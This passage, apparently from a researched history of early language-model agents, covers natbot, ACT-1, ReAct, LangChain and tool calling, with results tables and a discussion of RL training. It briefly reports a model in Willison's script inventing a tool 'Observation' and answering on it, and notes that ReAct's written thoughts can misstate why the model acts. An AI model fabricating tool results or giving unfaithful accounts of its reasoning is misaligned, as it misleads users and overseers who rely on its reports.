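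Unlike natbot, this approach can include every part of the page, but GPT-3 never processes the whole page at once. When given only the links at the bottom of a page, GPT-3 may still propose clicking one of them, which might explain the detour to the privacy policy. natbot's single prompt lets GPT-3 compare everything it receives, but leaves out whatever is off the screen or over the character limit.

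Shameem did no fine-tuning. He put the available actions and a few worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 used the actions well enough to find the right product, though it did not buy the AirPods. The WebGPT paper gives the unfamiliar command format as a reason for training GPT-3 to browse. Shameem's demo weakens that argument, but it doesn't show that prompting could replace WebGPT's training.

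Websites could also block natbot. One person who tried it told Friedman that Walmart's site had blocked it as a bot after about five seconds. A stronger language model would not necessarily fix this, because a site may detect a bot by how it moves the mouse or how quickly it clicks.

### ACT-1, a model trained to use software

Two weeks before natbot appeared, the start-up Adept announced a system that took the opposite approach. *ACT-1* (2022) describes a large Transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, that Adept had trained to use digital tools, including a web browser. Adept wanted to train a single model that could eventually use every software tool and website, much as GPT-3 had learned from a broad range of text.

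A Chrome extension gave ACT-1 a simplified version of the visible page and let it click, type and scroll. Adept designed this version to work across many websites. The wrapper was much like Friedman's, and the main difference was the model's training.

In Adept's videos, ACT-1 carried out a one-sentence request that would normally take more than ten clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customers. It also worked in spreadsheets, combined several programs and looked up facts it did not know. Adept said ACT-1 could correct a mistake after a single piece of human feedback. Natbot had no way to learn from its user, but according to Ecosyste.ms, Friedman's ideas for improving it included recording human feedback and using it to write better examples for the prompt. This would have improved the prompt without changing GPT-3 itself.

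Training may well have worked better than prompting, as Adept's videos suggest, but the two announcements cannot show how much Adept gained from it. Adept chose which tasks to show, sped up the footage and gave no success rates, and there are no figures for natbot either. The announcements do show that a couple of days of work on a frozen model was enough to produce the same kind of demonstration, though Friedman was much more open about how often his failed.

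### Browser agents in 2025 and 2026

Browser agents now draw on both approaches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have trained models to operate computers, as Adept set out to do, and many of these models can work from screenshots. But current wrappers still use parts of Friedman's design. Glama's *system prompt* contains the instructions for Browser Use, an open-source browser agent. They tell the model to interact only with numbered elements, and by default only elements in the visible part of the page are listed, as in natbot. The model also receives a screenshot with matching numbers, which the instructions tell it to treat as the "ground truth". It can also open new tabs, another of the improvements Friedman listed. Nous Research's *Browser Automation* describes an arrangement closer to Code as Policies, in which the model writes Python programs that control the browser through the same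 Chrome debugging protocol that natbot used. Another tool fills in saved passwords, payment cards and two-factor authentication codes. Such an agent can get much further through a purchase than natbot could, so a misplaced click can cost its user more money.

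## ReAct interleaves reasoning and action, October 2022

natbot asked GPT-3 for a command and nothing else. In October 2022, Yao and colleagues, a group from Princeton and Google, published a method that lets a model write down its reasoning between commands. They called it ReAct, from "reason" and "act".

The reasoning half of ReAct came from chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. The worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt include intermediate steps, so the model writes its own steps before answering. This helps with arithmetic and logic, but the model relies only on its memory for facts, and an early factual error can spoil every later step. SayCan acted in a real kitchen, but its language model never wrote anything about its plan or progress. ReAct puts reasoning, actions and results into a single stream of text.

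### Thoughts as actions

An ordinary policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ chooses from a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, such as the commands a game accepts. ReAct enlarges that set to

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ contains every possible piece of text. When the model chooses something from $\mathcal{A}$, the wrapper carries it out and adds the result to the context, as usual. When the model chooses something from $\mathcal{L}$, which Yao and colleagues call a thought, nothing happens in the world and no observation comes back. The context simply grows by the thought itself:

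$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

A thought can still affect the next action because it becomes part of the context the model uses to choose that action. Suppose the task is to put a clean knife on a countertop, and the model has just picked up a dirty one. With only commands and observations in the context, the model might give "go to countertop 1" a probability of 0.5 and "go to sinkbasin 1" a probability of 0.2, since the task mentions a countertop. If it first writes that it has the knife and needs to clean it, the probability of "go to sinkbasin 1" might rise to 0.9.

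Those numbers are invented, but the task comes from ALFWorld, a text-based household game, and the researchers published runs of it with and without thoughts. Without thoughts, the model found the knife in two moves, carried it to another countertop and tried to clean it in the sink without going to the sink first. The game replied that nothing happened, and the model repeated the same few commands until the run ended. With thoughts, the model took eleven moves to find the knife, partly because it worked through a list of likely places and passed six closed cabinets and drawers without opening any. But once it had the knife, it wrote that the next step was to go to the sink and clean it, and finished the task.

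The set $\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, so an agent learning from scratch would have to find the useful thoughts among countless useless ones. A language model already assigns high probability to the kinds of remarks people make while doing a task. Yao and colleagues therefore used a frozen 540-billion-parameter PaLM model and taught it the format with a few worked examples.

Separating thoughts from actions takes very little code. Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, released a script for playing ALFWorld with GPT-3. It sends everything the model writes to the game, including lines that begin with "think:", and then replaces the game's response to those lines with "OK." Each thought still uses up one of the 49 turns the script allows per game.

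*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on industrial 3D printing, still uses the ReAct notation to explain how a language model alternates between thoughts and tool calls.

### One question, step by step

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. Yao and colleagues gave the model the question without the passages, along with three commands:

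- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or five similar names if there is no such page.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" function in a browser.
- `finish[answer]` submits an answer and ends the task.

One question asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The thoughts and observations here are shortened.

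| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation | `Search[Colorado orogeny]` | An episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | No mention of the eastern sector, so look for that phrase | `Lookup[eastern sector]` | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | `Search[High Plains]` | The name can mean either of two regions |
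| 4 | The American one is needed | `Search[High Plains (United States)]` | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| 5 | That answers the question | `Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | – |

The third search returned an ambiguous result, and the fourth corrected for it. Adjusting to what happens is the second half of the working definition of agency. But a person wrote this sequence as an example for the prompt, so it shows the pattern the model had to continue rather than what the model could do.

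On a new question, the model writes the thoughts and actions, and Wikipedia supplies the observations. In one run, the model had to name the president under whom an American admiral had served as ambassador to Britain. The only clue to the admiral's name was that he had worked with the author David Chanoff. The model searched for Chanoff, then for Admiral William J. Crowe, and correctly answered Bill Clinton. If the model has not finished after seven steps, Yao's script submits an empty answer.

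The search tool was much weaker than the best retrieval systems of the time, which could find a relevant passage without being given the name of its page. Yao and colleagues chose the weaker tool because they wanted the model to search as a person would and to have to reason about what to look for.

### Twenty-eight worked examples

The researchers picked tasks at random from each training set, solved them by hand and typed their thoughts alongside their actions. In FEVER, the other test that used Wikipedia, the model has to decide whether the encyclopedia supports a claim, refutes it or gives too little information to tell.

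| Test | Trajectories written by hand | Used in each prompt | Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6 | 6 | Before every action |
| FEVER | 3 | 3 | Before every action |
| ALFWorld | 3 for each of 6 task types | 2 | Only at important points |
| WebShop | 1 | 1 | Only at important points |

That makes 28 trajectories in all. Adding more examples did not improve the results on HotpotQA or FEVER. Each ALFWorld prompt used two of the three trajectories for its task type, in either order, which gave six possible prompts per task type. Yao and colleagues tested all six to see how much the choice mattered. In ALFWorld and WebShop, where a task can take dozens of actions, the model determined when to write a thought.

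The thoughts in the ALFWorld examples serve several purposes. In a game about putting a clean lettuce on a dining table, the first thought breaks the goal into finding, cleaning and placing the lettuce. The second lists where a lettuce is likely to be, beginning with the fridge. Later thoughts note that a step is complete and state the next step.

To measure what the thoughts contributed, the researchers deleted them from the same trajectories and used the rest as an acting-only prompt. The comparison is well controlled because the tasks, actions and model stay the same.

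But the prompts helped the model a lot. Yao's script reads the type of each ALFWorld game from its file name and inserts two solved games of that type. When the task was to clean a knife, the prompt included an example of cleaning lettuce, and the model's first thought copied that example's wording almost exactly. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on such tasks to this similarity rather than to the reasoning.

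### Results on chores and shopping

ReAct's best results against trained systems came on ALFWorld. All the prompted methods used PaLM and played the same 134 games, none of them from the training set.

| Method | Best result | Average over six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% | 57% |
| Acting only | 45% | – |
| BUTLER, trained by imitation | 37% | – |

The 71% result comes from the best of the six prompts, chosen by its score on the test games. Someone who wrote two examples and used them without testing alternatives should expect closer to 57%. The other results in the table are also the best of several attempts, six for acting only and eight for BUTLER, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, did better than the best attempt of either.

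Yao and colleagues report that the success rate across the six paired trials was 62% higher in relative terms with ReAct than with acting only. They do not give an average for acting only, but this result implies one of roughly 35%. By that estimate, the thoughts raised the success rate by about 22 percentage points on average. With the best prompts, the increase was 26 points.

In ALFWorld, a ReAct prompt with two examples beat BUTLER, which had learned from 100,000 expert trajectories for each task type. This doesn't show that prompting beats training in general, because BUTLER was not the strongest trained system. According to a footnote in the ReAct paper, Micheli and Fleuret had fine-tuned GPT-2 on 3,553 task instances in 2021 and had done much better than BUTLER. Yao and colleagues left that system out because it had trained on all the task types together. That is a real difference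 in set-up, but it hardly seems to put ReAct at a disadvantage.

WebShop, the simulated shopping site, lists 1.18 million real products. A typical instruction asks for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, and a purchase succeeds only if it meets every requirement. On 500 test instructions, the success rates were:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 59.6% |
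| ReAct | 40.0% |
| Acting only | 30.1% |
| Imitation learning | 29.1% |
| Imitation learning and reinforcement learning | 28.7% |

With one worked example and no written reasoning, PaLM matched agents that had learned from about a thousand human demonstrations. Adding written reasoning gained another ten points. The first result matters at least as much to the question of whether prompting is enough, because it suggests that PaLM needed little more than an explanation of the shop's format.

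One pair of runs shows where the extra ten points may have come from. In both, the model had to buy a sixteen-pack of apple-cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. Without thoughts, it bought the first search result, a hundred-pack of strawberry-banana crisps for $85. With thoughts, it wrote down what was wrong with each of the first three results, opened the closest match and found the right flavour among its options.

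Human experts still did far better than ReAct. Yao and colleagues noticed that the experts looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often, while the prompted model tended to settle on a product early.

### A comparison with Inner Monologue

Inner Monologue had already put feedback from the world into a model's prompt. To test whether ReAct's thoughts added anything beyond such feedback, Yao and colleagues wrote a third version of the ALFWorld examples. Its thoughts can include the goal and the current sub-goal, but not whether a sub-goal is complete, what the next one should be or where an object might be.

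With these restricted thoughts, the best prompt succeeded in 53% of games, compared with 71% for full ReAct. In the knife game, the model wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", picked up a dirty one and put it on the countertop. The game continued because the knife was still dirty. The restricted thoughts gave the model no way to note that a step was missing, and it kept trying to put down a knife it was no longer holding.

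ReAct led the restricted version by 18 points with the best prompts, but by only nine when averaged over all six (57% against 48%). With the best prompts, the restricted version did better on cleaning tasks as a group (68% against 58%), despite the failure with the knife. It was also an imitation of Inner Monologue's style in a text game, without the robot's success detectors or human answers. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that planning in writing helps more than restating the current goal, but it gives little indication of how ReAct would have done on Inner Monologue's own tasks.

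### Results on questions

ReAct did worse when the task was to answer questions. HotpotQA scores count only answers that match the official one exactly.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Acting only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then chain of thought if it fails | 35.1% | 62.0% |
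| Chain of thought, then ReAct if attempts disagree | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best supervised systems | 67.5% | 89.5% |

On HotpotQA, a model with access to Wikipedia scored slightly lower than the same model answering from memory. This is surprising because the questions were written from Wikipedia pages. *ReAct Prompting* reports that ReAct scored 29.4% on a random sample of 500 questions. Access to Wikipedia did help on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ only by a date.

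Combining ReAct with chain of thought gave the best prompted results. In one combination, the wrapper runs ReAct first and falls back on chain of thought if ReAct has not answered within seven steps, or five for FEVER. In the other, it samples several chains of thought and switches to ReAct if no answer gets at least half the votes. Yao and colleagues describe this as letting the model decide when to switch, but people chose the rules and the wrapper applies them. The combinations needed only three to five sampled chains to match chain of thought with 21.

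Even the combinations reached barely half the supervised score on HotpotQA. Trained systems thus beat every prompt in the paper at answering questions, although a prompt beat trained agents at household chores and shopping.

### How ReAct failed

To see why, the researchers read 200 HotpotQA attempts, made up of 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method.

| Cause of a wrong answer | ReAct | Chain of thought |
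|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search that found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Reasonable answer that did not match the official wording | 29% | 28% |

Looking things up nearly eliminated invented facts but introduced other problems. The most distinctive was the loop, in which the model repeats its earlier thoughts and actions without making progress. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was their decoding method, which always picks the most likely next token. That seems plausible, because text that has already repeated itself several times will probably do so again, and a system that acts on the most likely continuation has no obvious way out. The acting-only run with the knife got stuck in the same way.

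Other reasoning errors were simpler. One question listed nine *Hairspray* cast members and asked for the middle name of an actress who appeared alongside them. The model began looking up the listed actors one by one, although the answer had to be someone not on the list.

Bad searches caused another 23% of the wrong answers. When a search returned nothing useful, the model often failed to think of a better one. This was partly because the search tool was weak and needed the exact name of a page, so a better tool might have fixed many of these cases without any change to the model.

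The last row of the table covers answers that were marked wrong because they didn't exactly match the official ones. For example, one question asked for the nationality of the man who developed an economics experiment, and the model answered "Israeli" when the official answer was "Israel-American". If every such answer had counted as right, ReAct and chain of thought would both have scored just under 50%. Supervised systems learn the expected style of answer from the training data, so part of their 40-point lead over ReAct probably reflects wording. Sometimes the official answer was out of date. When asked about the size of a hotel that had since expanded, only ReAct found the current figure.

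A right answer did not guarantee sound reasoning either. Asked whether the board game San Marco or About Time came out first, the model found a district of Venice called San Marco and a 2013 film called *About Time*, and concluded that San Marco came first, which was correct only by luck. Unsound reasoning lay behind 6% of ReAct's right answers and 14% of those from chain of thought.

### Reading and editing the thoughts

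People can inspect ReAct's written thoughts. In a blog post that November, Yao and colleagues said this approach was easier to interpret, diagnose and control. They showed one ALFWorld run that failed because a thought contained a false statement. After a person deleted the statement and added some hints to a later thought, the model completed the task. Editing two thoughts is much less work than typing dozens of commands, and a conventionally trained policy would be hard to correct this way in the middle of a task. But this was a single demonstration, and the person had to know what was wrong.

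The thoughts are also not a reliable record of why the model acts. In the banana-chip example, the model's last thought before buying named the pack of six as a good choice, but the model then selected the pack of sixteen, which the customer had asked for. A person checking only the thoughts would have stepped in to prevent a mistake the model was not about to make. They could just as easily miss a wrong action that followed a correct thought.

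### Smaller models and fine-tuning

All of these results come from a model with 540 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues also tested versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. At both sizes, prompted ReAct was the worst of four methods, behind direct answers, chain of thought and acting only. The smaller models apparently could not learn to combine reasoning and acting from six examples.

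Fine-tuning reversed the ranking of the methods. The researchers had the prompted 540-billion-parameter model answer training questions, kept 3,000 trajectories that ended in a correct answer, and trained the smaller models to reproduce them. At ReAct's 27% success rate on the test, collecting that many would take about 11,000 attempts but no human demonstrators. The researchers prepared equivalent training sets for the other three methods.

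After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four methods at both sizes. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the full-sized PaLM. Direct answers and chain of thought gained much less from fine-tuning and began to worsen after relatively few training steps. Yao and colleagues argue that this is because training on answers mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them false, while training on trajectories teaches it how to find facts, a skill that carries over to new questions.

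These results only partly support the claim that prompting is enough. The largest model needed only a handful of examples to produce useful trajectories, which fits the idea that a sufficiently good text predictor already has most of what acting requires. PaLM was a base model, so instruction tuning cannot explain its performance, although an instruction-tuned GPT-3 did better on ALFWorld, at 78.4%. But the ability to act from a prompt appeared only at great size, and a model with about a ninth as many parameters outperformed the prompted large model after a little training. Prompting probably left much of the large model's ability unused, since otherwise the smaller model would have learned to act better than its teacher could.

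The researchers expected the next improvements to come from training. They wrote that complex tasks need more demonstrations than fit in a prompt, and suggested fine-tuning on more human-written trajectories, training on many tasks at once and adding reinforcement learning. For people who wanted to try the method on their own tasks, *ReAct Prompting* recommends a ready-made ReAct agent in LangChain.

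## LangChain packages the pattern as a library, from October 2022

In October 2022, anyone who wanted a ReAct-style agent for their own task had to write the prompt, parser and loop or adapt the researchers' script. The programmer Harrison Chase put these parts into a free Python library called LangChain, which he released on 24 October. Chase (2025) describes it in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* as a side project of perhaps 800 lines. He had met people at meetups who were building experimental programs with language models, and he collected the patterns those programs shared.

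LangChain's *Philosophy*, a documentation page with a timeline, lists two components in the first version, a common interface to language models and a set of chains that ran predetermined steps for common tasks. The timeline dates the first general-purpose agents to December, but LangChain's *Commit Graph* (2022), a log of code changes, shows a work-in-progress version on 22 November.

Much of the library was an attempt to recreate projects seen on Twitter, according to the repository's front page two days after the release (LangChain, 2022). The library already included natbot and a question-answering method called self-ask, and Chase added a version of ReAct that day. In all three, the model's output determines what happens next, although the code called ReAct and self-ask "chains". Unlike these, the agents of November and December could work with almost any tools a programmer supplied.

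### From chain to agent

In a chain, the programmer fixes the order of the calls. For example, a simple chain that answers questions about a company's staff handbook might search the handbook, put the passages it finds into a prompt and have the model write an answer. It searches exactly once for every question, even if the search finds nothing or the question is simple arithmetic that doesn't require the handbook.

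In an agent, the model's output determines the next call. The model might search again with different words, use a calculator or answer immediately. The programmer still chooses the tools but no longer knows in advance which ones will run, how many calls there will be or what they will cost. But the agent can respond to an unhelpful search result, which the chain can't do unless someone has written a rule for that case.

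LangChain's early documentation listed WebGPT and SayCan as sources for the idea of feeding an action's results back to the model. WebGPT is the better example, since SayCan's language model never received a description of what its actions had done.

LangChain's *Agents*, a page from the same period, describes three types:

| Agent type | Tools it accepts | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| zero-shot-react-description | Any number, each with a description | Which tool to use, what to send it and when to stop |
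| self-ask-with-search | One, named "Intermediate Answer" | What to ask next and when to stop |
| react-docstore | Two, named "Search" and "Lookup" | Which of the two to use, what to send it and when to stop |

The last type reproduces the Wikipedia experiments from the ReAct paper. Self-ask, from an October 2022 paper by Press and colleagues, has the model break a question into simpler follow-up questions. LangChain's *Commit Graph* includes a sample run from February 2023, in which a user wants the hometown of the reigning men's US Open tennis champion. The model's first follow-up question is who the champion is, and the search tool returns Carlos Alcaraz. Its second is where Alcaraz is from, and the tool returns El Palmar in Spain, which the model gives as the answer. Nobody could have written the second question in advance, because it contains a name from the first search.

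### Inside the first general agent

The zero-shot-react-description agent combines ReAct's format with a list of tools. A simplified prompt might look like this:

```
You can use these tools:
Search: useful for searching
Calculator: useful for doing math

Write a Thought, an Action (Search or Calculator)
and an Action Input. You will receive an Observation.
Repeat until you can write a Final Answer.

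Question: I had twelve balls and lost one. How many are left?
Thought:
```

The library builds the tool list automatically from the names and descriptions the programmer provides. LangChain's *FORMAT_INSTRUCTIONS* explains each label in a few words. The prompt contains no worked examples, which is why the agent's name includes "zero-shot". ReAct had used 28 worked examples written by hand.

The November 2022 code then runs as follows:

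1. The model continues the text. It might write that it needs to subtract, followed by `Action: Calculator` and `Action Input: 12 - 1`.
2. Generation stops if the model begins a new line with "Observation". Without this stop condition, the model could make up the calculator's reply.
3. The parser checks the last line. If it begins with "Final Answer:", the program returns the rest of the line and ends.
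4. Otherwise, the parser takes the tool's name and input from the last two lines, and the program runs that tool.
5. The program adds the result, 11, to the text as an observation. It then adds a new "Thought:" and calls the model again.

LangChain's parser accepted very little variation in the model's output. If the model added a sentence after the action input, the last line no longer had the right label, and the program stopped with an error message that included "something has gone terribly wrong". A misspelled tool name also crashed the program until 6 December, when a contributor changed the agent code to return a generic reply if a tool didn't exist.

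This first version also had no limit on the number of steps, so a model that kept repeating the same search could continue until the text grew too long or the user stopped the program. Its examples set the model's temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely next token. Yao and colleagues suspected that this setting caused ReAct's repetitive loops. A later version of LangChain stops after 15 steps by default and has an option for handling parsing errors.

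The *Philosophy* page says that the first general agents wrote their tool calls in JSON, a structured data format. The November code reads plain labelled lines, so the page seems to describe a later design.

### A prompt replaces the trained router

This agent began as an attempt to implement AI21's MRKL system, and the code's comments call both the language model and the prompt the "router". LangChain replaced AI21's router training with a tool list and format instructions, so a programmer could add a calculator by describing it as "useful for doing math".

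LangChain's written prompts were less reliable than AI21's trained approach when the wording of a question changed. Max Woolf, who built a recipe chatbot for BuzzFeed, noted on his blog, minimaxir (2023), that a poor tool name or description could also stop LangChain from selecting the right tool. He called writing these descriptions a subtle form of prompt engineering.

A better model could make up for some of this loss. Woolf thought the LangChain workflow was particularly effective with text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model much more capable than the one AI21 had tested. Instruction tuning probably had some of the same effect as AI21's router training, which would help explain why the prompt didn't need worked examples.

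The new router also had a loop, whereas AI21's examples finished after one tool call. If the calculator returned an obviously wrong number, the model could try again. It could also combine tools in ways nobody had programmed. In *Fuzzy API composition*, a programmer used "almost no code at all, really" to connect a LangChain agent to the sports-statistics service Statmuse, a search engine and a calculator. The agent answered a question that Statmuse could not answer by itself, about how many points the Boston Celtics were allowing per game and the percentage change from the previous season.

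Tools for changing things appeared almost as quickly as tools for looking things up. By 6 December, contributors had added support for database commands that insert or update records, and a component for Bash, the command language used on many servers. A model could use these only after a programmer connected them, but then a routing mistake could alter a database instead of just producing a wrong answer.

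### The loop in a few dozen lines

By March 2023, some programmers found the loop more interesting than the library. In *The surprising ease and effectiveness of AI in a loop*, Matt Webb wrote that LangChain made it easy to call a model a dozen times to answer a single question, mixing in queries to Wikipedia and other databases. He also noted that ChatGPT's API cost a tenth as much as GPT-3's.

Price matters more for a loop than for a single reply, because each call sends the growing history again. Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens and each step adds 100. Over twelve calls, the model reads

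$$12 \times 500 + 100 \times (0 + 1 + \cdots + 11) = 12{,}600$$

tokens, about 25 times as many as in one call. At a tenth of the price, reading them costs only about two and a half times as much as one call at the old price.

Webb used LangChain, but Willison built the same kind of loop from scratch in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*. His script, "a few dozen lines of Python", let ChatGPT use a calculator and search Wikipedia and his own blog. It allowed up to five turns, and its prompt included one worked example.

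Willison called the script rough and his sample runs "very cherry-picked", yet one of them contains a questionable answer. When asked whether he had been to Madagascar, the model searched his blog and received a post about museums he had added to a website, including one in Madagascar. The text it received did not say that he had gone there, but the model wrote its own "Observation" that he had visited the museum, and answered yes. Willison told the model in his prompt to write "PAUSE" after an action, but the script had no stop condition to prevent it from inventing observations.

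A more serious weakness was that the calculator ran whatever the model wrote through Python's `eval` function, which can run code as well as do arithmetic. The basic loop is easy to write, but making it safe and reliable takes more work.

### Complaints about control

LangChain was supposed to save programmers some of that work, but it created more for Woolf. He spent about a month learning and testing the library for his recipe chatbot. The demonstrations ran, but they broke when he adapted them, and the conversations were poor even after he fixed the bugs. He returned to a simpler ReAct loop, which immediately gave better answers.

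In one of his examples, hidden parts of the library caused trouble. He wanted the chatbot to speak like a whimsical television chef, but LangChain ignored his instructions at first because he had passed them in through the wrong setting. With the right setting, the model greeted him in character, but the program crashed because LangChain's built-in prompt required every reply to be valid JSON and the parser could not read an ordinary greeting.

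Woolf also showed that some of LangChain's components did little more than standard Python or OpenAI's own library. He had a rival package to promote, but insisted that this was not why he wrote the post. Other users had similar problems. LangChain's *Commit Graph* records a contributor who had to reach through several layers of objects to change an agent's prompt, and then proposed a simpler way.

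Chase later accepted much of this criticism. He wrote that negative feedback increased around the summer of 2023, with complaints about hidden prompts, outdated documentation and updates that broke existing programs. He found the demand for more control harder to address, because the simple interfaces that had helped people get started now restricted them. When LangChain announced version 0.1.0 in January 2024, it described the earlier package as having become "bloated and unstable".

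The company responded with LangGraph, a lower-level library released in early 2024. A programmer lays out the program as a graph of steps and decides where the model can choose the next step and where the order is fixed. LangGraph can also save a program's state and pause it for human approval, so a developer can let an agent search freely but require a person to confirm a purchase. Chase promised that LangGraph would have no hidden prompts. By October 2024, the company had marked most of LangChain's original chains and agents as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using them.

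### Tool calling moves into the model

In 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, which removed the need for the fragile parser, and other model companies followed. The programmer sends the model a list of functions with their names, descriptions and inputs. To use one, the model replies with a separate, structured tool call, so the program no longer has to find the tool's name in ordinary prose. The program still runs the function and returns the result, so the loop is unchanged.

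This made chatbots like Woolf's easier to build, because a model could talk like a television chef without breaking the format of its tool calls. LangChain's documentation now describes output parsers as mainly useful before tool calling and similar features became widely available.

Model companies also began training their models to make these calls. In a sense, this brought back MRKL's trained router, but one general model now handles tools it has never encountered, with no training by the programmer. McDonnell, in *The Near Future of AI is Action-Driven*, had expected training to be necessary. Around the end of 2022, he imagined a customer-service agent that checks a meal-kit company's cancellation policy, calculates how soon an order will ship and passes a late request to a human. He thought LangChain made it easy to supply the tools but doubted that the latest GPT-3 would use them consistently.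 He expected the best results from reinforcement learning on the outcomes a business wanted.

### Thinner and thicker libraries

LangChain released version 1.0 on 20 October 2025, almost exactly three years after the first version. The new version replaced all the old chains and agents with a single type of agent, built on LangGraph and centred on the tool-calling loop. The old code moved to a separate package, `langchain-classic`. On the same day, the company announced $125 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Chase claimed 80 million downloads a month, but automated installations can inflate such figures, which makes them a poor guide to how many people build agents with the library.

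The layer programmers use has therefore become thinner in one respect, since one kind of agent has replaced many and the model handles the format of tool calls. According to LangChain's package description from April 2026, programmers can get started in under ten lines of code. But those lines rely on much more machinery than the original 800 lines, including LangGraph's systems for saving progress and resuming interrupted work.

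Deep Agents, which LangChain released in March 2026, adds planning tools, a virtual file system and a way for an agent to give parts of a task to other agents. The company recommends it for long jobs such as research and coding. LangChain also sells LangSmith, a platform for monitoring and testing agents, so it has a commercial interest in its view that agents are easy to prototype but hard to make reliable. Woolf's month of debugging supports that view, although part of his trouble came from LangChain itself.

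## What "no reinforcement learning on the language model" meant

LangChain left the choice of language model to the programmer. From late November 2022 one popular choice was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. The usual description of the 2022 systems, that they acted with no RL on the language model, therefore needs some care. It can mean any of three things:

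- Nobody used RL to teach the model the task at hand.
- Nobody had ever used RL on the model, for any purpose.
- Nobody used RL on any part of the system.

The table checks each system against all three, with WebGPT added as a contrast.

| System | Language model and its earlier tuning | What else people trained | No RL on the model for the task | No RL on the model ever | No RL in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
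| VirtualHome planner | GPT-3 and Codex, base models | Sentence-matching model (supervised) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SayCan, April | FLAN, instruction-tuned | Arm policies (imitation), value functions (RL) | Yes | Yes | No |
| SayCan, August | PaLM, base model | The same | Yes | Yes | No |
| MRKL | J1-Large, base model | Ten prompt vectors (supervised) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inner Monologue, tabletop | InstructGPT, instruction-tuned | Pick-and-place policy in simulation (imitation) | Yes | Probably | Probably |
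| Inner Monologue, kitchen | PaLM, base model | SayCan's policies and value functions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Code as Policies | Codex, base model | Object detectors (supervised) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| natbot | text-davinci-002, instruction-tuned | Nothing | Yes | Yes, at least directly | Yes, at least directly |
| ReAct, main results | PaLM, base model | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangChain with text-davinci-003 | RL from human feedback | Nothing | Yes | No | No |
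| WebGPT, final version | GPT-3, tuned on browsing demonstrations | Reward model (supervised) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WebGPT, RL version | The same, then RL | Reward model (supervised) | No | No | No |

All the 2022 systems pass the first test. The kitchen robots fail the last one because SayCan used reinforcement learning to train its value functions, but that training did not change a language model. A separate language model turned each skill's label into numbers for the robot's networks, and Ahn and colleagues kept it frozen while they trained the rest.

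The final version of WebGPT passes all three tests, which counts against treating the absence of RL as what was new in 2022. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 with RL, but left those models out of their main evaluation. Unlike ReAct, WebGPT was built with thousands of browsing demonstrations and human judgements. "No training of the model on the task" describes the change better, and it excludes MRKL, whose router needed supervised prompt tuning.

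### What OpenAI's models had been through

The "probably" and "at least directly" entries come from a confusion over OpenAI's model names. In March 2022 OpenAI published a paper on InstructGPT, which described a way of tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions:

1. Contractors write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. Contractors compare pairs of the model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer.
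3. An RL algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the first model in small steps towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

OpenAI used the name InstructGPT both for models it trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and for models it sold to programmers, such as text-davinci-002. Many people assumed it had trained the models it sold with RLHF too. The forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this mistake about text-davinci-002. Its author had spent months discussing the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, none of whom pointed out that OpenAI had not used RLHF on it. A side note on OpenAI's blog had mentioned only a "similar but slightly different" method.

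OpenAI cleared this up in its "Model index for researchers". According to the index, text-davinci-002 came from supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of text, demonstrations written by people and model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI called the method FeedME and had also used it for text-davinci-001 and two smaller models. Only text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, came from PPO against a reward model. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account, and Scale was in a position to know, since it supplied OpenAI with human feedback. (Scale shortens the names to davinci-002 and davinci-003. OpenAI later sold a different model called davinci-002, which OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models.)

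RL may still have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said the highly rated outputs it was trained on came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. If RL had shaped some of those models, text-davinci-002 learned to copy text that RL had shaped. Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained them, so it is unclear whether RL indirectly influenced text-davinci-002, the model that natbot's script called.

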